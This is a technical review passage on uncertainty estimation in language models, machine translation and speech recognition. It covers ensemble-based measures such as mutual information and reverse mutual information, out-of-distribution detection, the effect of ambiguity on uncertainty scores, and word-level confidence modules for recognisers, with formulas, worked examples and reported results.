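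Over long outputs, the entropy of a calibrated model's own text should match its log loss on human text. Log loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives to each human-written token. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that entropy rose as two older models generated more text. Cao and colleagues compared entropy with log loss in newer models with up to 72 billion parameters, and found the same rise in entropy when the models continued stories, encyclopedia articles and computer programs.

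According to the fitted trends, ten times as many parameters reduce the calibration error by only about 11% on ordinary text, but by half on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that a rare token can disrupt the text that follows, and that larger models trained on more text always encounter new rare cases. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, too far in the largest models, and raised the log loss on human text. It is uncertain how far these results apply to translation, because a source sentence restricts what can come next much more than the opening of a story does.

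The link between calibration and search persists in newer translation models. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, found that increasing a model from 7 to 13 billion parameters hardly improved the agreement between its probabilities and human quality ratings. They then trained models directly to improve this agreement. For each of about 2,000 English sentences per target language, they collected 16 candidate translations and scored them with an automatic quality model. Training increased the correlation between these scores and the translation model's log-probabilities for the candidates.

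Before this training, beam search with 5 partial outputs did worse than choosing the best of 10 samples with a quality model. Afterwards, it matched choosing the best of 100. Human raters compared 200 of the new model's English-to-Chinese translations with those of a strong existing model of the same size, and preferred the new model's in 106 cases and the existing model's in 32. Kumar and Sarawagi gained at most 0.4 BLEU points by adjusting the probabilities of models that were already trained. Wu and colleagues changed the models' weights and used a separate quality model as a teacher, so part of their gain probably comes from the teacher's additional information about what makes a good translation.

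They use "calibration" to mean correlation with quality. A translation agency that used the new probabilities to choose which sentences to check would therefore still need labelled examples to estimate how many of the unchecked sentences are wrong.

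## Ensembles and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A translation model may divide its probability between "leaves" and "departs" because it has learned that both are good translations, or because its training data included too little text about ships to favor either word. Disagreement within an ensemble helps to distinguish the two cases. Models trained on the same data from different random starting values should divide the probability in much the same way if the data contained both words in similar contexts, but they may well differ if it contained almost nothing relevant.

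### Dividing the entropy of one token

Suppose M models each give a distribution P_m over the next token, and let P̄ be the average of these distributions. The entropy of the average, H[P̄], measures total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies measures data uncertainty, because it reflects only the spread within each model's distribution. The difference is

I = H[P̄] − (1/M) ∑ H[P_m].

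Writing out the entropies and replacing P̄ with (1/M) ∑ P_m where it stands outside the logarithm gives

I = (1/M) ∑_m ∑_y P_m(y) ln (P_m(y) / P̄(y)).

For each member, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its distribution and the average. This divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so I is 0 only if all members have the same distribution. I is the mutual information between the token and the choice of member, which measures how much seeing the token would tell someone about which member produced it.

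The table applies the formulas to three members that choose among three tokens.

| Members' probabilities | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives 0.98 to a different token and 0.01 to the others | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Each gives one third to every token | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| All give 0.98 to the same token and 0.01 to the others | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The ensembles in the top two rows have the same average distribution, one third for each token, so no score computed from the average alone can distinguish them.

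### From one token to a whole sentence

For a sentence, the same formulas require a sum over every possible output. Malinin and Gales instead estimate the result from outputs that the ensemble produces anyway. With S random outputs y_s of length L_s, they estimate total uncertainty per token in two ways:

joint estimate = −(1/S) ∑_s (1/L_s) ln P̄(y_s | x)

chain-rule estimate = (1/S) ∑_s (1/L_s) ∑_l H[P̄(y_l | y_<l, x)]

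For a single output, the joint estimate is the output's negative log-probability per token and the chain-rule estimate is its mean token entropy, both computed from the ensemble's averaged probabilities. The chain-rule estimate varies less when there are few outputs, because it uses the whole distribution at every position. The joint estimate uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the outputs, so it depends more on which outputs the system produced.

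Beam search produces each candidate only once, whereas random sampling would produce probable sentences more often than improbable ones. Malinin and Gales therefore weight each candidate in proportion to its probability raised to the power 1/T. A higher T gives the less probable candidates more influence. For example, two candidates with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02 get weights of 0.67 and 0.33 if T = 1, but 0.52 and 0.48 if T = 10.

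An ensemble can average its members' probabilities per token or per sequence, and the results differ. Suppose one model gives each word of "ship sails" a probability of 0.9 and another gives each word 0.1. Averaging per token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the phrase. Averaging per sequence gives (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. Per-sequence averaging assumes that a single model generated the whole phrase, so after "ship" it puts more weight on the model that gave "ship" the higher probability. It matches the formulas for whole sentences, but Malinin and Gales got better outputs from averaging per token.

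### Reverse mutual information

Estimating mutual information for sentences takes a lot of computation. The average over y in its formula uses each member's own distribution, so an exact estimate requires separate outputs from every member. In an ensemble of ten models, each model would have to decode every sentence on its own. Adding up the token-level mutual information along the ensemble's joint output takes less computation, but this estimate does not approach the true value however many outputs one uses.

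Malinin and Gales introduced reverse mutual information (RMI) to avoid this problem. It swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence:

RMI = (1/M) ∑_m ∑_y P̄(y) ln (P̄(y) / P_m(y)).

Here the average over y uses P̄, the distribution from which the ensemble decodes. Each member already computes a probability for every token during decoding, so the only extra work is comparing those probabilities. Suppose two members give a five-word translation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.26, which average 0.38. The translation contributes (ln(0.38/0.50) + ln(0.38/0.26)) / 2 = 0.05, or 0.01 per word. If the members instead give it 0.75 and 0.01, their average is still 0.38, but the contribution is 1.48, or 0.30 per word.

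With enough randomly sampled outputs, this estimate approaches the true RMI. Beam search doesn't sample at random, so in practice the weighted estimate is only an approximation. Unlike mutual information, RMI can't be subtracted from the total uncertainty to get the data uncertainty. In the example where each member favours a different token, RMI is 1.98, which is more than the total uncertainty of 1.10.

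### Finding bad translations and transcripts

Malinin and Gales trained ten English-to-German translation models, ten English-to-French translation models, and six speech recognisers on 960 hours of English audiobooks. Within each group, the models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data.

The ensembles produced better output than single models. For English to German, the BLEU score was 28.8 for a single model, 29.9 with averaging per sequence and 30.1 with averaging per token. On clean audiobook recordings, the word error rate (WER) was 5.6% for a single model, 4.5% with averaging per sequence and 4.2% with averaging per token. Malinin and Gales suspect that averaging per token suits beam search because beam search also decides token by token. Ensembles of four to six translation models, or two or three speech models, gave most of the improvement.

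They then tested how well several scores ranked the outputs by quality. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) in percent, computed from the top output with averaging per token. The mutual information is the token-level estimate, which takes little compute, and the RMI is the joint estimate.

| Test set | Total, joint | Total, chain rule | Mutual information | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
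| Clean audiobooks | 65.9 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Difficult audiobooks | 71.7 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| Recorded meetings | 66.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| English–German news | 45.8 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| English–French news | 39.0 | 25.9 | 29.8 | 32.4 |

The joint estimate of total uncertainty was best on every test set. An output can be wrong because the input is hard or because the models lack knowledge, so an estimate that omits either kind of uncertainty loses information about errors. The joint estimate also has an advantage over the chain-rule estimate because it scores only the words in the output, while entropy also counts the alternatives. Counting them does little harm in speech recognition, but in translation many of the alternatives are good, and the PRR for English to German fell from 45.8 to 28.1.

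The ranking was similar for single tokens in the transcripts. Malinin and Gales measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. A random score would have an area equal to the token error rate. On clean audiobooks, where 3.8% of tokens were wrong, the area was 36.3% for the log-probability of the written token, 34.7% for entropy and 32.7% for mutual information. On the meetings, where 41.2% of tokens were wrong, the areas were 74.6%, 71.7% and 71.8%, respectively.

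### Finding unfamiliar inputs

Knowledge uncertainty should be more useful for detecting out-of-domain inputs, since the models learned little about such inputs from their training data. Malinin and Gales tested the speech recognisers on harder audiobooks, recorded meetings and French speech. They tested the English-to-German translation models on audiobook transcripts, news sentences with their tokens in random order, and news sentences already in French or German. The table gives the AUROC in percent for distinguishing these inputs from ordinary ones. The scores use every candidate in the beam.

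| Unfamiliar input | Total, joint | Total, chain rule | Mutual information | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: difficult audiobooks | 76.3 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| Speech: meetings | 97.9 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Speech: French | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Translation: audiobook transcripts | 74.1 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Translation: shuffled English | 82.7 | 82.9 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Translation: French | 21.7 | 27.1 | 65.2 | 79.6 |
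| Translation: German | 34.9 | 40.8 | 76.1 | 89.2 |

The choice of uncertainty score made little difference for speech. Malinin and Gales explain that a recording carries information about the speaker, the language and the background noise as well as the words. Speech models also normally have very low uncertainty, so total uncertainty rises clearly on unfamiliar recordings. A translation model receives only a sequence of tokens, and its total uncertainty is high even on ordinary sentences because they can be translated in many ways.

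Total uncertainty did worse than chance on French and German sentences. Malinin and Gales inspected the outputs and found that the ensemble had copied the source sentence with high confidence instead of translating it. The AUROC of 21.7% means that a French sentence usually received a lower uncertainty score than an English one. A translation agency that checked only the most uncertain sentences would therefore tend to miss the untranslated French. Reversing the score would help detect French but make it useless for detecting shuffled English.

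Disagreement between members can reveal the copying, as a simple example shows. Suppose that at one position in an ordinary English sentence, all ten members give two good words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The total uncertainty is 0.67 and the mutual information is 0. At one position in a French sentence, nine members give the copied word a probability of 0.99, and the tenth gives it 0.5 and the rest to one other word. The total uncertainty falls to 0.22, but the mutual information rises to 0.10. The French sentence therefore looks safer than the English one by total uncertainty but more doubtful by mutual information.

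RMI benefited most from the other candidates in the beam. Using all five candidates instead of only the top output raised its AUROC from 70.9% to 79.6% on French and from 76.0% to 89.2% on German. Detection worked better for translation with T = 10, which gives lower-ranked candidates more weight, and for speech with T = 1. Malinin and Gales suggest that the lower-ranked candidates in translation are often as good as the top one and so carry useful information, while a recording has only one correct transcript.

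They also compared RMI with simpler measures of disagreement from earlier work on translation. The variance of the members' probabilities came close to RMI on French input, at 77.7%. Another measure used BLEU to compare the translations produced by each member. It reached only 46.8%, although it required a separate decoding run for every member.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

An ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as a single model, which is a serious obstacle for large language models. Liang and colleagues note that the parameters of these models are too numerous, and often too inaccessible, for the usual approximations to a distribution over parameters. According to *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the computation required has led most researchers working on these models to use approximations that need less of it.

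Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout stays on after training, so each run uses a slightly different network and the runs can serve as ensemble members. Much of the earlier work on uncertainty in translation used this method. Malinin and Gales chose separately trained models because ensembles of them had consistently done better in earlier comparisons, even with far fewer members.

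Ensemble distillation trains a single "student" model to imitate the ensemble, so that only the student has to run after training. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* averages the members' distributions at each token, under teacher forcing, and trains the student on a weighted mixture of the usual loss on the correct token and a loss that measures how far the student's distribution is from the ensemble's average. For translation, the researchers store the ensemble's predictions for the most probable tokens, so distilling a large ensemble adds almost nothing to the student's training time.

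The student retained much of the ensemble's gain in both BLEU and calibration. The paper also reports results for labelling names in news text. In English, an ensemble of nine reduced the calibration error from 5.5% to 3.0%, or to 3.3% with its student. In German, the ensemble reduced the error from 8.5% to 4.3%, or to 5.7% with the student.

But averaging the predictions removes information about how much the members disagree. Three members that each favour a different token and three that spread their probability evenly would both train the student to give each token one third. Even a well-calibrated student could therefore be unable to distinguish a sentence with many good translations from one that the ensemble could not handle. The paper identifies another form of distillation, which trains the student on the whole set of predictions instead of their average, as a way to preserve both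 kinds of uncertainty.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach doesn't use output probabilities at all. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, measured how far a sentence's internal representation lies from those of the training sentences. The model's encoder produces a vector for each source token, and averaging these vectors gives one vector z for the sentence. Ren and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to the vectors of 100,000 training sentences and computed the Mahalanobis distance,

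MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

In one dimension, this is the square of the number of standard deviations between z and the mean. The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training sentences vary a lot.

A sentence can also be unusual for reasons unrelated to its domain. Ren and colleagues therefore fitted a second Gaussian to a broad collection of web text and subtracted the distance to it from the distance to the training data. A medical sentence at a distance of 9 from the training data and 4 from the web text has a relative distance of 5. An oddly worded news sentence might have distances of 9 and 12, and its relative distance of −3 suggests that it belongs to the training domain.

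The test used an English-to-French model trained on a standard translation dataset. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing other kinds of text from in-domain test sentences. Perplexity is computed from the model's output.

| Kind of text | Relative distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 38.9 | 39.2 |
| Medicine | 84.0 | 36.3 |
| Koran | 95.7 | 65.7 |
| Information technology | 95.9 | 34.3 |
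| Subtitles | 96.9 | 35.9 |
| Reddit comments | 94.3 | 63.3 |

Perplexity scored below 50% on four of the six kinds of text, so the model was usually more certain about those four than about ordinary input. Misplaced certainty on unfamiliar text therefore extends beyond sentences in the wrong language. COMET, used without a reference translation, did little better, scoring from 43.5% to 72.4%.

The relative distance failed on legal texts. These shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did, which Ren and colleagues think may explain the failure. If the legal texts were familiar to the model, not flagging them was correct.

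The method also flagged some text that the model could handle. It separated a standard set of news sentences from the in-domain test data with an AUROC of 79.8%, although the model achieved 39.9 BLEU on those sentences. Ren and colleagues found that perplexity was reasonable for choosing which outputs to keep when the inputs were familiar, but that combining it with distance worked much better when the inputs were unfamiliar.

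The distance adds almost no computation and needs only one model. But it requires access to the model's internal vectors and a sample of its training data, which users of a commercial translation service usually don't have.

### The Shifts benchmark

Unfamiliar inputs are not always translated badly, so a test that only separates familiar from unfamiliar text can reward the wrong behaviour. Malinin, Band and colleagues argue that uncertainty should rise with the likelihood and size of an error, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Their benchmark, *Shifts* (2021), tests accuracy and uncertainty together on translation and on the prediction of weather and vehicle movements. Most earlier benchmarks for such tests consisted of images.

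The translation part uses 62 million English–Russian sentence pairs for training, mostly from news and parliamentary texts. The final test combines 3,000 news sentences with 3,063 sentences from Reddit. Professional translators corrected the mistakes in the Reddit sentences before translating them into Russian, so the references are in standard language. Annotators marked seven kinds of irregularity in the original Reddit sentences, including slang, spelling mistakes, missing capitals and emojis.

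In *Shifts*, an ensemble of three models scored 30.1 BLEU on news and 21.5 on Reddit. The paper measures uncertainty as the negative log-likelihood averaged over five candidates from beam search. With this score, the ensemble was only slightly better than a single model at separating Reddit from news, with an AUROC of 80.1% against 79.2%. The difference was also small on the development data, which used a different pair of test sets, at 69.3% against 68.9%.

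The negative log-likelihood of an ensemble measures total uncertainty, so the small difference doesn't show that disagreement is useless for detecting Reddit text. The translation baseline did not include a measure of knowledge uncertainty, but the weather part did. When ten models predicted the type of rain or snow, entropy detected unfamiliar climates and seasons with an AUROC of 66.8%, and RMI with 83.7%. RMI was worse for finding wrong predictions, scoring 56.9% on a measure that combines accuracy and uncertainty, compared with 58.2% for the highest averaged probability. Malinin and Gales also found that, in translation, total uncertainty was better for finding errors and RMI was better for finding unfamiliar inputs.

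On weather data, *Shifts* reports a temperature prediction error of 1.39 for a single neural network, 1.32 with dropout and 1.17 for an ensemble of separately trained networks. Each figure is the average error as correct values gradually replace the predictions, starting with the most uncertain. Dropout thus achieved about 30% of the ensemble's improvement, though the proportion could be different for translation.

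### The objection from ambiguity

All these methods assume that disagreement shows a lack of knowledge. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that this holds only if each input has one correct answer. They define knowledge uncertainty by comparing the model with the truth. If p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's distribution, then

−∑ p* ln p = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

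The left side is total uncertainty, H(p*) is data uncertainty, and the KL divergence is knowledge uncertainty. Grouping answers by meaning prevents different wordings of the same answer from counting as ambiguity.

When there is only one correct answer, H(p*) is 0 and knowledge uncertainty is −ln p for that answer. If the model gives each of three answers a probability of one third, knowledge uncertainty is 1.10 whichever answer is correct. High entropy therefore guarantees high knowledge uncertainty. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, so strong disagreement among its members also guarantees high knowledge uncertainty. Low entropy does not guarantee low knowledge uncertainty, but a model that is accurate on average cannot often be both confident and wrong.

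The guarantee fails when several answers are correct. In the earlier example, three members each give 0.98 to a different answer. If all three answers are equally correct, the ensemble's average matches the truth, so knowledge uncertainty is 0 although mutual information is 0.99. Mutual information can also be too low. If all three members instead give 0.98 to the same answer, mutual information is 0 and entropy is only 0.11, but the KL divergence from the truth is 1.98.

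Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed from p alone can avoid this problem. For any p, the true distribution might equal p, which makes knowledge uncertainty 0, or the only correct answer might be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so knowledge uncertainty is at least ln K.

The argument was tested on questions whose distribution of correct answers was estimated from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", there were 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Each score was judged by how often it correctly identified which of two questions had the higher knowledge uncertainty. An ensemble of three language models from different families did so for 85% to 87% of pairs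 when questions had a single answer. On two sets of ambiguous questions, it reached only 50% to 51% and 58% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of semantic entropy and of scores from the models' internal states also fell sharply, and on the most ambiguous questions many scores did worse than chance.

Tomov and colleagues name translation among the tasks with several valid outputs, but their experiments cover only question answering. Their example of an ensemble that is right on average can be interpreted another way. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between each member and the ensemble's average. If that average is exactly right, mutual information equals the members' average divergence from the truth. In the example, each member is badly wrong about which answers are correct, and only the combination is right. The warning given by high mutual information would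 be unnecessary for someone who uses the whole ensemble but justified for someone who uses one member.

It is also unclear how often such ensembles occur in translation. Malinin and Gales trained their members on the same sentence pairs, which pushes them towards the same frequencies of alternative wordings. Tomov and colleagues combined language models from three developers, which may have favoured different valid answers because their training data differed. In translation, RMI detected French and German input well despite the many correct outputs, but input in the wrong language is an extreme case. On ordinary English–German news, RMI had a PRR of only 28.9. Testing how well it tracks knowledge uncertainty there would require many human translations of each sentence to estimate the true distribution.

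### Separating the sources of uncertainty

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, studied ambiguity by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. One version had a single correct answer. Another had several acceptable answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third left out a detail needed to answer it, so the only correct response was to ask for clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five language models, without ensembles, and computed PRR up to 75% rejection.

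Every score did worse when the model's lack of knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. The PRR of the sequence probability was 58% on questions with one answer, 42% on questions with several, and 44% on a mix of single-answer and incomplete questions. The corresponding figures for semantic entropy were 59%, 43% and 44%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a PRR of 61% on single-answer questions but only 26% on questions with several answers.

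These declines are large, but the scores remained well above chance, unlike many of those in *The Illusion of Certainty*. This may be partly because Goloburda and colleagues accepted any valid answer as correct, whereas Tomov and colleagues measured how closely the model's probabilities matched the true distribution. A model can name a correct princess every time and still assign the wrong probabilities to the possible answers. A translation agency mostly cares whether the translation it receives is good, so the test that accepts any valid answer is closer to its needs.

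The two kinds of ambiguous question also caused opposite errors. Questions with several valid answers raised the uncertainty scores, because the probability was divided among the answers, as it is among equally good translations. When a question lacked a detail, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. OPUS-MT made the same kind of error with the mechanic's gender. A single threshold cannot correct both errors, since it would have to be higher for some sentences and lower for others.

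Several researchers have responded by measuring ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds an ambiguity signal to the uncertainty score and finds that this improves error prediction for all the models, scores and datasets tested. Some of its models need training examples with ambiguity labels, which may not exist for a given task. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) argues that medical question answering needs a faster method than repeated sampling or several auxiliary models.

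*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) generates possible interpretations of the input and measures uncertainty from them, without producing answers. Answers reflect both ambiguity in the question and gaps in the model's knowledge, so leaving them out helps separate the two. It also saves computation when the system will ask for clarification anyway. In translation, such a method might list a male and a female mechanic as two interpretations and have the system ask the client which is meant. It would help less with "Das Schiff läuft um neun aus", which has one interpretation but many good translations. The system would still have to determine whether its models differ in wording or in meaning.

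## Word-level confidence in speech recognition

Speech recognition is the easiest of the three tasks for uncertainty estimation because a recording usually has only one correct transcript. When a recogniser divides its probability between "ship" and "sheep", the split reflects uncertainty about which word the speaker said, so a low probability is a better sign of an error than it is in translation.

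The token probabilities of Whisper, an open speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, can help find transcription errors without any further training. *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) used Whisper to transcribe seven Russian recordings of 20 to 40 minutes, mostly lectures. Flagging the 5% or so of words with the lowest scores caught 35% of the wrong and extra words, while random flagging would catch 5%. Comparing Whisper's transcript with that of a second recogniser, or with its own transcript of the slowed-down audio, did not reliably do better.

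A spoken word can have several written forms. Whisper can output "cat", "Cat" or the two tokens "C" and "at", so the probability of one spoken word is split among them. Missing words, noise and silence cause greater problems.

### Word posteriors in older recognisers

Older recognisers stored candidate transcripts in a lattice, a network in which each link is a word and each path is a transcript. The posterior probability of a word is the total probability of all paths that contain it.

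In *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, Mangu, Brill and Stolcke illustrate this with ten candidate transcripts of "I'm doing fine". The most probable one, "I do inside", has a probability of 0.16, but every word in it is wrong. The word "doing" occurs in seven of the other candidates, whose probabilities sum to 0.49, compared with 0.29 for "do". Choosing the word with the highest posterior probability at each position gives "by doing fine", which has only one error.

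Mangu and colleagues merge the lattice into a confusion network, a row of positions with competing words at each, so that words can be compared by position. Some paths have no word at a given position, so the network includes an empty word with its own probability. If "at" has a probability of 0.4 and the empty word 0.6, the transcript omits "at", but the network still records a 40% chance that the transcript is missing a word there.

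The number of candidates at a position also helped indicate whether the most probable one was right. On telephone conversations with a word error rate (WER) of about 37%, a quarter of the positions had only one candidate, and it was right 97% of the time. Another quarter had two, and the more probable one was right 90% of the time.

Word posteriors tend to be too high because a lattice leaves out many possible transcripts. The ten candidates in the example have a total probability of 0.79. If the recogniser had considered only those ten, the posterior of "doing" would have been 0.62 instead of 0.49. Developers therefore corrected posteriors with a small additional model, such as a decision tree.

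A lattice can be compact because older language models conditioned on only the previous word or two, so different beginnings could share a continuation. In an autoregressive model, each prediction depends on every earlier token, so the alternatives form a tree whose branches never rejoin, and summing over all the paths that contain a given word takes too much computation. That leaves only the softmax probability of each output token, with no empty word to indicate an omission.

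*Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) compared an older recogniser with an autoregressive one of similar accuracy. Raising the minimum confidence for keeping an utterance (a separately recorded stretch of speech) steadily lowered the older system's WER on the utterances that remained. The autoregressive system's WER jumped when the threshold was near the top of the range, so some of its most confident transcripts were among its worst.

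### Training a confidence module

Li and colleagues' remedy was a confidence module, a small network that estimates whether each token is correct. The recogniser's weights stay fixed. The recogniser first transcribes training recordings with parts of the audio masked, so that it makes more mistakes for the module to learn from. It keeps the eight best candidate transcripts for each recording.

A program then aligns every candidate with the reference and labels each token 1 if it matches and 0 if it is wrong or extra. For the reference "A B C D" and the candidate "A C C D", the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1.

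Finally, the module learns to predict these labels from three things the recogniser computes at each token: a summary of the relevant audio, the decoder's internal state and a vector for the token. Once trained, it works without a reference transcript. It has one layer of 256 units and increases the recogniser's parameter count by 0.4%.

A transcript can contain a wrong word even when all its tokens are labelled correct. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence ...*, give the example of "good morning" transcribed as "go morning". The reference has the tokens "go", "od", "morn" and "ing", and the transcript lacks only "od", so its three tokens all match although its first word is wrong. They therefore label whole words and train the confidence module to give each word's confidence at its last token.

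### Normalised cross-entropy

Speech researchers often evaluate confidence with normalised cross-entropy (NCE). If c_i is 1 for a correct word and 0 for an incorrect one, p_i is its confidence, and a is the share of the N words that are correct, then

NCE = (H(c) − H(c, p)) / H(c),

where H(c) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) and H(c, p) = −(1/N) ∑ [c_i ln p_i + (1 − c_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

H(c) is the loss from giving every word the same confidence, a. NCE is the fraction of that loss that the actual scores remove, so it is 1 for perfect scores, 0 for a constant score of a, and negative for scores that do worse than that constant.

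Suppose 90 of 100 words are correct, so H(c) is 0.325. Scores of 0.95 for every correct word and 0.45 for every wrong one give an NCE of 0.67. A confidence of 0.99 for every word gives −0.44, because NCE heavily penalizes the ten confident mistakes. A constant confidence of 0.9 would have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) but an NCE of 0.

On clean audiobooks, Li and colleagues measured a token-level NCE of −0.20 for softmax confidence and 0.19 for their module. On difficult audiobooks, softmax had the higher NCE, at 0.13 against 0.02. They then rescaled both kinds of score with a curve fitted to held-out recordings. After rescaling, the module had the higher NCE on both sets, at 0.34 against 0.17 on clean audiobooks and 0.28 against 0.17 on difficult ones. The module also ranked tokens better on both sets, and rescaling did not affect this because it keeps the scores in the same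 order.

A more accurate recogniser does not necessarily have better confidence scores. Adding a separate language model lowered the WER on clean audiobooks from 7.5% to 6.8%, but also lowered the word-level NCE of softmax confidence from 0.27 to 0.10. The module's NCE hardly changed.

### Words missing from the transcript

If the reference is "A B C D" and the transcript is "A C D", the labels are 1, 1, 1. The missing B gets no label or score because it has no token in the transcript. A perfect module would give all three tokens a confidence of 1, although the WER is 25%.

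Qiu and colleagues added a network that predicts how many words are missing from each gap, including the gaps before the first word and after the last. It treats the number as a Poisson variable, a standard model for counts, and outputs the expected value. If D, I and S are the expected numbers of missing, extra and wrong words in a transcript of L words, the estimated WER is

(D + I + S) / (L + D − I).

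For a ten-word transcript with D = 0.5, I = 0.2 and S = 0.8, this gives 1.5 / 10.3, or about 15%.

Predicting missing words made the WER estimates only slightly more accurate, lowering their root mean squared error on Google voice searches from 0.226 to 0.216. Training the module to predict whether the whole utterance was correct helped more with finding error-free transcripts, raising the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.810.

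These additional tasks can also change the confidence of neighbouring words. In one address, the recogniser dropped "upsal" and wrote "absolut" instead of the next word, "at". The module trained on all three tasks lowered the confidence in "absolut" from 0.62 to 0.24. However, it left another wrong word at 0.92 and lowered the correct "pa" from 0.99 to 0.88.

Averaging word confidences is a doubtful way to score an utterance. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that on difficult audiobooks, the average of a confidence module's token scores ranked utterances worse than the plain log-likelihood, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.50 and 0.53 respectively. A network trained to distinguish complete correct transcripts from the recogniser's own candidates reached 0.68.

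Another approach is to let the recogniser write a placeholder where it is uncertain. In *RAS*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) let one placeholder stand for several words, including words the recogniser would otherwise have left out. Their score is the share of correct words minus penalties. The penalty is 1/N for each wrong, missing or extra word, where N is the length of the reference, and about half that for each word covered by a placeholder. They set the smaller penalty using 980 judgements by 42 people.

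For the reference "the ship leaves at nine", the transcript "the sheep leaves nine" scores 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2. With placeholders for "ship" and "at", it would score 3/5 − 1/5 = 0.4.

Replacing Whisper's low-confidence words with placeholders raised the score on audiobooks only from 0.860 to 0.865, while training the model to write the placeholders itself raised it to 0.881. On speech that mixes English and Mandarin, training raised the score from −0.11 to 0.48. But the share of correctly transcribed words also rose, from 59% to 74%, so much of the gain came from better recognition rather than better placement of placeholders.

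### Scores and ranks from beam search

Softmax confidence is the probability of one token given the tokens before it, while beam search chooses the transcript with the best total score. Suppose that after "the", a recogniser gives "sheep" a probability of 0.6 and "ship" 0.4, and then gives "leaves" 0.5 after "sheep" and 0.9 after "ship". Beam search chooses "the ship leaves", which scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, over "the sheep leaves", which scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The confidence in "ship" stays at 0.4, although "leaves" is evidence for it.

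Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, derive a limit on such confidences. If a token has rank r at its position, then r tokens, including itself, have at least its probability. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

softmax confidence ≤ 1/r.

A second-ranked token cannot have a softmax confidence above 0.5, no matter how often such tokens are correct in winning transcripts. In practice the values are well below this limit, so confidence is too low for many of these tokens. It is too high for others, and a single temperature cannot correct both errors.

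The SR-CEM module uses eight numbers for each token: its score, its rank, the total score of the tokens before it, the total score of those after it, and the four highest scores at its position. None of these numbers comes from the recogniser's internal states, so the same design works with different kinds of recogniser. The token-level module has about 600 parameters, compared with 70,000 or more for the other modules in the study.

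Jia and Van hamme emphasise maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions, whereas ECE is the average gap. On clean audiobooks, SR-CEM had a token-level MCE of 4.50% and an ECE of 0.30%, compared with 20.04% and 1.75% for softmax confidence. ECE can be low even when the error among doubtful tokens is large, because most tokens are correct and have high confidence. However, MCE depends on a single group, which may be small.

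Part of SR-CEM's advantage over softmax confidence seems to come from the type of recogniser. The main experiment combined the autoregressive decoder with a second scorer, which softmax confidence did not take into account. Without the second scorer, the MCE was 8.12% for SR-CEM and 16.11% for softmax.

For whole words, the best method depends on whether the user needs calibrated scores or a good ranking. The table compares softmax confidence, SR-CEM and a larger module with 100,000 parameters that reads the recogniser's internal states. All figures are percentages.

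| Test speech | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, larger module | AUROC, SR-CEM | MCE, softmax | MCE, larger module | MCE, SR-CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 93.1 | 91.2 | 89.9 | 17.9 | 23.3 | 8.2 |
| Clean audiobooks, transducer recogniser | 90.8 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 12.0 |
| Noisy audiobooks | 92.6 | 92.4 | 89.1 | 24.8 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| Volunteers' recordings, modules trained on audiobooks | 79.2 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 47.2 | 34.9 | 32.8 |
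| Volunteers' recordings, modules trained on similar speech | 79.2 | 86.2 | 89.1 | 47.2 | 12.8 | 12.2 |

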